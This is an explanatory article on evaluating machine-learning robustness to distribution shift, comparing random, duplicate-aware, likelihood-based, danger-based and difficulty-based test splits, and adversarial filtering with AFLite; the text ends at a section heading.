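# Measuring robustness to distribution shift: difficulty-based test splits and data similarity measures

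## What does a score on a random test split leave out?

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train a machine-learning model and that of the data it is later used on. It occurs, for example, when a spam filter trained on last year's email is used on this year's, or when a classifier of medical scans is moved from one hospital to another. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance under such a shift. Researchers can seldom gather data from every place where people will use a model, so they often try to estimate its robustness with the dataset they already have, by picking test examples that are harder than average or unlike the training examples. Models usually score lower on these tests. Researchers disagree about whether the lower scores show a lack of robustness, and the disagreement starts with the weaknesses of the ordinary random test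 split.

A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input (a photograph, a sentence, a scanned page) with its correct label. Before training, developers set aside part of the dataset as a test set. The model learns from the rest, called the training set, and the developers then count how often it labels the test examples correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

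A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, commonly 80% to training and 20% to testing. Classical learning theory assumes that both sets come from the same joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, an assumption that rarely holds in practice, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). When it does hold, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future data, with only sampling error. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score within about 0.6 points of that on 95% of random tests of 10,000 examples. But the score only estimates accuracy on more data from the same source, with the same mix of subjects and the same repetitions.

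### Copies on both sides of the split

Most large datasets contain repetitions, such as several photographs of one scene or hundreds of forms from one template, and a random split often puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. If a test example has one near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset, an 80/20 split puts that near-duplicate in the training set with probability 0.8. If it has k near-duplicates, at least one is in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2^k, which is 96% for two and over 99% for three. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines MalVis, a collection of 1.3 million images that encode Android programs for malware classifiers. It reports that 15.6% of the images have a pixel-identical copy and that, after a random 80/20 split, 14.2% of the test images had one in training,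 about what this arithmetic predicts.

The effect on accuracy is easier to see in RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Models have to sort the pages into sixteen types, such as letter, invoice and resume. The standard split has 320,000 training pages and 40,000 test pages. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) looked for test pages that repeat a training page, either as a second scan of the same page or as the same template filled in with other values. For each test page, they took the ten nearest training pages according to CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and then compared the printed features and recognised text of each pair. On pairs they had judged by hand, the procedure made no false matches and missed about one true match in six. It found a matching training page for 35.2% of the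 test pages. The share was 82% for specifications and 4% for handwritten pages.

They then dropped those pages from the test without retraining the models. The fifteen models that had trained on the dataset scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the 25,923 pages that remained. The remaining pages might just be harder, so Larson and Leach also ran zero-shot models, which choose among the sixteen category names without any training on RVL-CDIP and so cannot gain from the duplicates. The scores of six of these models, five of which use the page image, changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. The missing duplicates are therefore the best explanation of the fall for models that use the page image. The evidence is less clear for models that use only the recognised words. The scores of four large language models of this kind changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, so the remaining pages may be slightly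 harder for them.

The original score is still a valid estimate of accuracy on new pages from the same tobacco archive, because about one in three of those pages would also have a counterpart in the training set. It is a mistake to read the score as accuracy on documents in general.

Overlap can also raise every model's score without changing the models' ranking. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) found that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a widely used set of small photographs, had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. Replacing these test images with new ones from the same source raised the error rates of six networks by 2.7 points on average but did not change their ranking.

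### Robustness, difficulty and similarity

A test set without duplicates still comes from one source. The effect of a change in source depends on which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) describes which inputs occur and P(Y|X) describes which label goes with a given input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and other sources call a change in P(Y|X) concept drift.

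Receipts in RVL-CDIP, for instance, have the label "budget". Suppose an office runs a classifier trained on this dataset over receipts from 2024. This is covariate shift, because the inputs look different but the correct label is still "budget". If the office files its receipts under "invoice", the correct label has changed, and a model that keeps predicting what it learned will be consistently wrong. Splits of a single dataset mostly imitate covariate shift, since both parts use the same labelling scheme.

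Discussions of covariate shift often confuse robustness, difficulty and similarity. Robustness is a property of a model under a particular change of data, and estimating it takes at least two scores, one from before the change and one from after. Difficulty is a property of an example. A difficulty score ranks examples by how likely models or people are to get them wrong, or by a proxy such as length. Similarity is a relation between two examples or two sets of examples. Researchers compute it from a representation of the examples, such as word counts or a neural network's internal activations, and don't need to know which examples anyone gets wrong. An example can therefore be hard but familiar, like an ambiguous page on a letterhead that appears throughout the training set, or easy but unfamiliar, like a plainly laid-out invoice from an industry missing from the training set.

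The audit of RVL-CDIP includes a real example of test data that is easy but unfamiliar. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 pages from other sources, largely recent files that had never been on paper, and kept only clear examples of twelve of the sixteen document types. SigLIP, a zero-shot image model, scored 56.2% on the original test and 92.3% on these pages, so they were much easier for a model that had not trained on the tobacco archive. Seven image models that had trained on the archive scored 21.6 to 27.9 points lower on the new pages than on the original test. Wrong labels in the training data account for a good part of that loss, since the same models gained 10.0 to 15.7 points on the new pages after retraining on corrected labels, but they still scored well below their results on the original test.

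The formal definition of covariate shift is too broad to separate these cases. A test set made only of hard examples has a different P(X) from the training set, so it counts as covariate shift whether or not its examples resemble the training data. Nearly any drop in accuracy on a selectively chosen test set can therefore be described as a drop under distribution shift.

### Standard splits and random splits

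Random splits were once proposed as a reform in language processing, where researchers usually used a standard split, a fixed division of a dataset that every new paper reuses. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) suspected that researchers who compete for years on one test set unintentionally fit their systems to its peculiarities. Publication adds to the effect, because few experiments that fail to improve on the standard split are published.

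Gorman and Bedrick retrained six part-of-speech taggers that other researchers had published between 2000 and 2018. These programs mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On the standard split of the Wall Street Journal text in the Penn Treebank, the published ranking held, and every difference between two taggers was statistically significant. Most of the ranking also held on twenty random splits of the same text. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, which was 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. The Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one of the twenty random splits, and it was worse on two. On random splits of a re-annotated portion of the same text, it was never significantly better, and it was worse on fourteen. Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone trying to establish a new best system also test on many random splits, with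 a statistical correction for the number of tests.

Gorman and Bedrick's argument is persuasive about comparing systems, but it doesn't show that the scores themselves are realistic. One of their observations suggests otherwise, since the taggers scored slightly higher overall on the random splits. They attribute this to shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the test set. Shuffling makes such uneven counts much less likely because it spreads an article's sentences across the training and test sets. The training data then usually includes much of the vocabulary of the articles used for testing. This is a milder form of the overlap in RVL-CDIP.

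Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits overestimate performance too, and that researchers who cannot collect new test data should split their data in deliberately biased ways. This reply started the dispute over harder splits. Random splitting is still the default, as Larson and Shah (2026) note in *Splytters*, which describes a software library with 31 ways of dividing a dataset. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), takes a milder position than the 2020 reply, arguing that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

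### A worked example

Suppose a trained model stays fixed, and the data it will be used on falls into four groups, according to whether an example closely resembles any in the training set and whether it is easy or hard. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 60% | 96% |
| Familiar, hard | 20% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 15% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar, hard | 5% | 50% |

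A random test contains the four groups in these proportions, so the model scores 0.60 × 96 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 87.6%. It scores (0.20 × 70 + 0.05 × 50) / 0.25 = 66% on a test of all the hard examples, and (0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 50) / 0.20 = 80% on a test of all the unfamiliar examples.

The model scores 21.6 points lower on the hard test than on the random test, but only 7.6 points lower on the unfamiliar test. The larger drop occurs without a change in familiarity, since four-fifths of the examples in both the hard and random tests are familiar. Anyone who used the 66% score on the hard test to predict the score on unfamiliar data would guess 14 points too low.

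A second, hypothetical model does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar examples, scoring 96% on all easy examples and 70% on all hard ones. It scores 89.5% on the random test and 70% on the hard test, a drop of 19.5 points, which is nearly as large as the first model's. Its score doesn't drop at all on the unfamiliar test, so it is as robust to unfamiliar data as a model can be. The hard test barely distinguishes the two models, even though they differ in exactly what a study of robustness to unfamiliar data is meant to measure.

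The first model's 80% accuracy on unfamiliar data is also an average. Compared with familiar examples of the same difficulty, its accuracy on unfamiliar examples is 6 points lower when they are easy and 20 points lower when they are hard. Only a comparison at equal difficulty shows this. These numbers are also simpler than real data, because a quarter of the examples are hard in both the familiar and unfamiliar groups. If unfamiliar examples are more often hard, a test set of hard examples will contain a larger share of them, and its score will reflect both difficulty and unfamiliarity.

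The example leaves out the effect of the split on training. Examples put in the test set are removed from the training set, so each way of splitting produces a different model. If researchers hold out all the hard examples, the model trains only on easy ones, and its accuracy on the familiar-hard group will probably fall below 70%. Many examples in that group will also stop being familiar, because some of their closest relatives were other hard examples that are now in the test set too. The drop in accuracy then reflects both the make-up of the test set and the loss of training data.

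Experimenters can sometimes separate the effect of changing the test set from the effect of changing the training set. In their malware study, Larson and Leach kept one image from each group of near-duplicates and split the remaining images into training and test sets. In MaleVis, another collection of malware images, this removed 58% of the images, and the accuracy of a standard image network fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. The smaller training set could have caused the drop, so they kept the new test set and put the duplicates of the training images back. They did this for MaleVis and four other collections, which made the training sets 1.2 to 2.3 times as large, and accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. The drop therefore came from removing test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set. However, the images they removed from the training set were redundant. A difficulty-based split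 removes hard examples that the remaining data may not replace, so its effect on training is much less likely to be negligible.

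## How are test sets built from the hardest examples?

To make a difficulty-based split, researchers score every example in a dataset for difficulty, then put the hardest, say the top 20%, in the test set and the rest in the training set. This requires no new data or labels. The choice of difficulty score almost entirely determines what the split tests.

The simplest difficulty score is the length of the input. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, tried it on SPIDER, a set of 8,034 English questions that a model has to translate into SQL, the standard database query language. They put the longest questions in the test set and trained T5-base, a small language model from 2020, on the shorter ones. T5-base got 78.6% of the queries right on a random split and 50.0% on the length split. But length is a rough measure of difficulty, and in many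 tasks it hardly matters. Other scores use how probable a text is, how dangerous a traffic scene is, or which models got an example right.

### Likelihood Splits

Godbole and Jia's own proposal is to score each text by its probability according to a language model. They argue that no training set can contain every unusual sentence that users will write, so a reliable system has to learn from common sentences how to handle rare ones. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 assigns a probability to each token of a text (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms:

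s(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The texts with the lowest scores go into the test set.

Besides SPIDER, they split SNLI and BoolQ. SNLI has 569,018 sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BoolQ has 12,697 yes/no questions about short passages. For both datasets, the score covers only the second text, given the first, because a sentence that is ordinary on its own can be unlikely after another. For SNLI, the prompt to GPT-2 also included the correct label.

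GPT-2 can score texts without changes, with a short prompt such as "write a database question", or after fine-tuning, which is further training on the dataset. Fine-tuning adapts GPT-2 to the dataset's style, but it also raises the probability of the texts it trained on, which would distort their scores. Godbole and Jia avoided this by cross-fitting. They randomly divided each dataset into three parts, fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on two parts and used it to score the third. They repeated this until every text had a score from a copy that had not trained on it.

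Length still affects the result, because each additional token adds a negative number to the sum. A question of 10 tokens with probability 0.2 each scores 10 × ln 0.2 = −16.1. A question of 20 tokens with probability 0.4 each scores −18.3, so it counts as rarer even though each token is more predictable. Godbole and Jia therefore made another version of each split, in which they grouped the texts by length and took the least likely share of every group. They also considered perplexity, which averages over the tokens, but this overcorrected for length and moved short texts into the test set.

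Two more rules keep the test fair. In SNLI and BoolQ, the examples of each label are split separately, so that the training and test sets have the same mix of labels. In SPIDER, examples are swapped between the sets until every element of the SQL programs in the test set, such as a function name, also occurs at least once in training. Otherwise, a model would lose points on elements it had no chance to learn.

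Accuracy fell on all three datasets:

| Dataset and model | Random split | Likelihood split | Likelihood split, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 78.9% |

Godbole and Jia mostly present these results as relative increases in the error rate, which are 59% for SPIDER, 93% for SNLI and 33% for BoolQ. SNLI has the largest relative increase, but its error rate rose by only 8.4 points, from 9.0% to 17.4%, compared with 12.6 points for SPIDER. Length explains about two-fifths of the increase on SPIDER. On the other two datasets, controlling for length made the test slightly harder.

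The scores also depend on how the split is made. T5-base scored 64.8% on SPIDER when Godbole and Jia cross-fitted with five parts instead of three. It scored 61.8% when they used a larger version of GPT-2, although the likelihoods from the two versions had a correlation of 0.96. A difference of four points between two systems therefore means little unless both were tested on exactly the same split.

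A split that relies on one model's scores could be unfair to that model. Adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model, has this fault. To check whether likelihood splits share it, Godbole and Jia fine-tuned GPT-2 on the SPIDER task. T5-base beat it by 9.3 points on the random split, 8.8 points on the likelihood split and 11.4 points on the likelihood split with length controlled. On the length split, which doesn't use GPT-2, the gap was 10.1 points. So there is no sign of a consistent handicap for GPT-2, at least on this dataset, probably because the score measures the probability GPT-2 assigns to the question, not whether GPT-2 can answer it.

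### Does low likelihood mean rare or hard?

Likelihood measures how rare an example is. Rare examples aren't necessarily hard, but in these datasets they often are. SPIDER includes a complexity rating for each SQL query. Among the questions selected using GPT-2 without fine-tuning, 25% need an "extra hard" query, compared with 16% in a random split, even though GPT-2 had no access to the queries.

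People also find the rare SNLI pairs harder. Godbole and Jia estimated human accuracy from the pairs that five annotators had labelled, and it fell from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the likelihood split. They point out that the models' accuracy fell further, which suggests that the test is not just a collection of mislabelled or ambiguous pairs. But the annotators had not trained on either version of the training set, so their accuracy fell because some of the pairs are harder, not because the training and test data differ.

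On SPIDER's development set (held-out questions for tuning), T5-base scored 80.6% with a random split and 64.8% with the split from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. If the only change had been the larger share of complicated queries, it would have scored 77.2%, so that share accounts for about 3.5 of the 15.8 points lost. T5-base also did worse within every difficulty category, falling from 92.3% to 81.3% even on easy queries. Some of the remaining gap could come from rare words, unfamiliar combinations of program elements, length (which this version of the split doesn't control), or differences in difficulty that the four broad categories miss.

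Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on the rare texts and testing on the common ones. T5-base scored 83.9% on SPIDER and ELECTRA-large scored 96.7% on SNLI, both well above their random-split scores, so a mismatch in likelihood between training and test texts can't by itself explain why the original splits are hard. Godbole and Jia conclude that the original splits are hard because models must generalize to rare examples. But the scores would look much the same if common examples were easier for any model, whatever it had trained on, so the result doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

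### Dangerous driving scenes

In some applications, the hard cases worth testing are the dangerous ones. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) builds a test split from such cases for trajectory prediction, the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic scenes, most of them uneventful.

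Their score starts with measurements for each road user, such as speed and acceleration, and for each pair of road users, such as the time until they would collide. They convert each measurement so that a larger number means more danger, then add up the highest values from the scene using fixed weights. A scene's score combines the scores of all its road users, with more weight for those close to the ones whose paths the model must predict, and adjusts for how many there are.

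If a driver brakes in time, the recording shows no near miss, so this score alone would overlook some risky scenes. Stoler and colleagues therefore also score what would have happened if a road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while the others moved as recorded. They keep the higher of the two scores.

Researchers held out the most dangerous 20% of about 170,000 scenes and tested two prediction models, MTR and A-VRNN. The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded path a predicted path hits. MTR's rate was 0.044 on ordinary scenes and 0.100 on the dangerous ones, an increase of 127%. A-VRNN's rate rose from 0.042 to 0.099, an increase of 136%. With a random split, the rates changed by less than 2%.

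MTR's predictions were almost as accurate in the dangerous scenes, where their average distance from the true path rose from 0.72 to 0.74 metres. The higher collision rate is therefore weaker evidence of a serious failure under distribution shift than it appears. An error of the same size is more likely to make a predicted path cross another road user's path in a crowded junction. Even the recorded, real paths had a higher collision rate in the dangerous scenes, 0.017 against 0.005. Collisions and near-collisions are also part of the score used to select the scenes, so the selection itself accounts for some of the increase.

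A rough calculation also suggests that leaving dangerous scenes out of training did MTR little harm. If its rate is 0.044 on the safer 80% of scenes and 0.100 on the other 20%, its rate on all scenes is 0.8 × 0.044 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.055. When MTR trained on a random sample that included dangerous scenes, its rate on a random test was 0.061. If leaving those scenes out had done much harm, the first rate should be clearly higher than the second, but it is slightly lower. The comparison is inexact because the published rates are averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

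In August 2026, several of the same researchers generalized the method in *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026), which defines a split with two functions. The first maps each scene to a number or other description, and the second uses these descriptions to choose which scenes to hold out. Researchers can change either function without changing the other, and they can compare the resulting tests because all of them come from the same recordings.

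Navarro and colleagues made three tests from about 45,000 Waymo scenes. EgoSafeShift holds out the 15% with the highest danger scores, calculated from the viewpoint of the self-driving car. BackgroundAgents holds out the 15% with the most bystanders, meaning road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. The researchers then deleted the bystanders from these test scenes, which should barely change a robust model's predictions. Environments holds out groups of scenes with unusual road layouts, so it is closer to a dissimilarity-based split. The table gives the average change for five models between ordinary validation scenes and test scenes. Position error is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predicted ones.

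| Test | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Whether a model's performance seems to drop can depend on the metric. On BackgroundAgents, predictions became much less accurate but collisions fell, probably because there were fewer road users to collide with.

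The choice of baseline matters as well. For a model called Wayformer, position error rose from 2.11 metres on EgoSafeShift's ordinary scenes to 2.36 metres on its dangerous ones, an increase of 11%. But when Wayformer trained and tested on random splits, its error was 2.33 metres. Most of the apparent deterioration is there because removing the dangerous scenes made the comparison set easier. (Each model trained only once per split, so small differences may be chance.)

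Navarro and colleagues also warn that relative increases in errors can be misleading. AutoBot, the smallest of the four established models they tested, had the largest relative increase in collisions on EgoSafeShift (45%), but its collision rate on the dangerous scenes (0.032) was still the lowest of all. They therefore report two scores for each model. "Quality" compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that uses only the car's own past movement, and "stability" compares them with the same model's errors on random splits. Ranking the models by quality gave nearly the reverse of the order by stability.

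### Difficulty from the answers of thousands of models

Length, likelihood and danger are all guesses about what models will get wrong. With enough test results, researchers can look at what models did get wrong. Designers of school and university entrance exams have long done this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

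P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and a question's difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A language model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, 50% on one of difficulty 1, and 12% on one of difficulty 3. A stronger model with ability 3 has chances of 98%, 88% and 50% on the same questions. In practice, only the models' right and wrong answers are known, and software searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by difficulty is the same as ranking them by how many models got them wrong.

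Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied this to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how open language models perform on standard tests. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 1,319 | 5,870 |
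| MATH | Competition mathematics, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 |

The ranking is very stable. A random quarter of the models gave almost the same order of questions as the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. The ranking also held for two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. Kordi and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions of item response theory, with extra parameters for things like guessing, but these gave odd results. One placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

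Human measures of difficulty predicted this ranking poorly. The best was answer length in MATH, with a rank correlation of 0.56, followed by the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, at 0.49. Neither measure predicted it well in other datasets. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and answer length had one of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro. School grade was also a poor predictor. For example, an ARC question for third-graders, about a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving, ranked in the hardest tenth for models.

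### Training at one level and testing at another

Kordi and colleagues then used the ranking to test whether models generalize between levels of difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin, using seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each result is the accuracy on a bin after fine-tuning minus the accuracy before it.

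The gains generally shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test bins widened, and sometimes the model ended up worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, training the largest Qwen model on the easiest bin helped with the neighbouring bins, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard training data is enough by itself, and that developers need a range of difficulties in both training and test sets.

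The evidence is uneven, though. On ARC, fine-tuning gave almost no gain in any bin, even a neighbouring one, so the results there reveal little about the effect of a difficulty gap. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately, while the Llama models gained nothing in most bins. Models already answer most questions in the easy bins correctly, so a small gain there is weak evidence of a failure to generalize. The losses on BBH are more convincing evidence. Since every run trained on a single bin, the experiment doesn't show how much better a mixed bin of the same size would have done.

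Several earlier studies had reached more optimistic conclusions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones for preparing a model for hard questions. They sorted questions with six human measures, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and one measure from models' losses. Their main result is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provides:

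Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, after training on easy data, hard data or none. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy data has recovered 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that it recovered between 70% and 100%. They mostly used Llama-2-70b, with only 8 to 10 examples in the prompt or 160 for training. They think that so few examples bring out what a model has already learned rather than teach it new skills. Easy data recovered less when the difference in difficulty was larger. For college science questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

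Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five official difficulty levels as easy. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of a 500-problem test after fine-tuning on easy problems only, and 35.4% after fine-tuning on all levels. They then used easy problems to train a reward model that judges each step of a solution, and used it to guide reinforcement learning on problems of every level. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier system trained on all levels.

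Most of the gain over plain fine-tuning on easy problems came from the easy half of the test, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of about three problems. The reward model helped more on hard problems when it was used to weight the votes among many attempted solutions.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend the opposite. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the model solved it in five or ten attempts, then trained the model by reinforcement learning on a tenth of the data. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 34 to 39 points after training on the hardest tenth and by 3 to 15 points after training on the easiest. Much of this difference is explained by their training method, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The model therefore learns nothing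 from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

However, a random tenth of the problems gave gains of 29 to 36 points, so choosing the hardest problems added only 1 to 5 points over random selection. Pikus and colleagues also report better generalization to a much harder mathematics competition, but that test had 15 problems and the difference was one problem.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the four studies made different comparisons:

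| Study | Measure of difficulty | Test questions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human, two or three groups | Hard only | Training on hard data |
| Sun and colleagues | Official levels, two groups | All levels | Training on all levels |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model's own success rate | Ordinary test set | Training on easy, medium or random data |
| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models, ten bins | Every other bin | No fine-tuning |

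Hase and colleagues find that fine-tuning on one of easy or hard data is nearly as good as fine-tuning on the other, while Kordi and colleagues find that neither helps much. These findings can both be true if, for instance, each kind of data adds only a little. Pikus and colleagues tested on questions of mixed difficulty, so their overall gains don't show whether hard training data helps with easy questions.

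Another explanation, from Kordi and colleagues, is that human labels don't isolate difficulty for models. Groups that people call easy and hard may overlap heavily in how difficult they are for models, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks. This is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues checked that accuracy fell on harder questions under all their measures, and they got similar results with the measure that came from models.

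### Is a gap in difficulty a distribution shift?

Splitting data by difficulty formally creates a distribution shift, but not always a covariate shift. A difficulty score that depends only on the input, such as its length, produces covariate shift. A score based on right and wrong answers also depends on the label, so the split can change which label goes with a given input.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 nearly identical receipts, of which 90 are labelled "budget" and 10 are labelled "invoice". Most models answer "budget" every time, so the ten exceptions count as the hardest and go into the test set. A model trained on the other 90 then gets all ten wrong. The split has turned inconsistent labelling into concept drift, because the test receipts look just like the training receipts and differ only in their labels. Kordi and colleagues looked for label errors among their hardest questions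 and found few, with only five in GSM8K's hardest bin (less than 4%).

An ordinary difficulty-based split can't show whether a gap in difficulty between training and test sets does harm of its own, because it changes both sets together. The ten-bin experiment is better suited to this question because it tests models on the same bin after training them on different ones, which keeps the difficulty of the test questions fixed. On MMLU-Pro and BBH, how well a model did on a given bin depended on how far away its training bin was, as one would expect if a gap in difficulty acts as a real shift.

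The cause may still be something other than difficulty. BBH contains quite different tasks, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. If some tasks or subjects are much harder for models than others, they will fill the hard bins, and a model trained on an easy bin will have seen different material. Kordi and colleagues did not match the bins by subject. Difficulty scores don't show such a mismatch, because two questions can have the same score and nothing else in common.

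## For whom are the hard examples hard?

A difficulty score always refers to particular test-takers, who may be people, one model or thousands of models. The Rasch model assumes that all test-takers find the same questions hard and differ only in ability, which isn't true of people and language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy and that it would be surprising to see a leading model fail. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly, but on average they succeeded consistently on only 85.8% of the groups of four related prompts.

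A test built from the hardest examples therefore depends on whose errors set the ranking. The dependence is strongest when the ranking comes from a single model, called the adversary. Researchers use the adversary either to filter an existing dataset or to guide people who write new examples.

### Filtering with AFLite

The best-known filtering method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the full procedure:

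1. Researchers fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. For WinoGrande, they used 6,000 of 53,000 examples.
2. They run the remaining examples through the adversary and record its internal activations as their representations, which stay fixed from here on.
3. They train a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from the representations of a random subset, and apply it to the examples outside the subset. They do this many times with different subsets.
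4. Each example gets a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. They remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided the scores reach a threshold.
6. They go back to step 3 with the examples that are left, and stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), for instance, used 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. If an example was outside the training subset for ten of the classifiers and nine of those ten predicted its label, its score is 0.9 and it is removed. If only seven predicted it, its score is 0.7 and it is kept.

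Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, with the 2019 language model RoBERTa as the adversary. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original dataset to 62.6% on the filtered one. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Repeating the rounds also matters, because accuracy fell only to 72.1% when the researchers removed the same number of examples in one pass with one classifier.

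AFLite filters the whole dataset before it is split, so the training and test sets contain the same kinds of examples. This drop is therefore not a failure under distribution shift.

The argument for AFLite is that it removes examples a model can solve by a shortcut. SNLI has many of these, because the people who wrote its second sentences left clues in their choice of words. RoBERTa got 72.0% of the labels right from the second sentence alone, although there are three labels and the task is to compare two sentences. On the filtered data, it got 48.5% this way. Le Bras and colleagues also planted shortcuts in artificial data, where the classes formed concentric circles that no straight line can separate. They gave 75% of the points extra numbers that revealed the class. AFLite removed most of these points, after which a linear model could no longer do the task but a more flexible one still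 could.

Some evidence suggests that training on filtered data makes models more robust. HANS is a separate test aimed at models that judge sentence pairs by shared words and similar structure. On its three groups of difficult cases, RoBERTa scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% after training on filtered SNLI, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI, which is three times as large. The results were about equal on two other collections of tests. The benefit was small for photographs. An image network classified 10.4% of a set of unusually hard pictures correctly after training on filtered data, 8.5% after training on a random sample of the same size, and 20.6% after training on all the data.

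These results support filtering for choosing training data. They give weaker support for filtered test sets, because a linear classifier can predict an example easily either when it contains a shortcut or when it is simply easy. Among photographs of monarch butterflies, AFLite kept pictures such as one of a cocoon and removed typical views, even though recognising a typical butterfly is part of the task. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples along with the shortcuts.

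Their results also suggest that the choice of adversary matters. RoBERTa beat BERT, an older model, by 1.3 points on the original SNLI. Its lead grew to 5.6 points when RoBERTa was the adversary and to 9.6 points when BERT was.

### Eighteen adversaries

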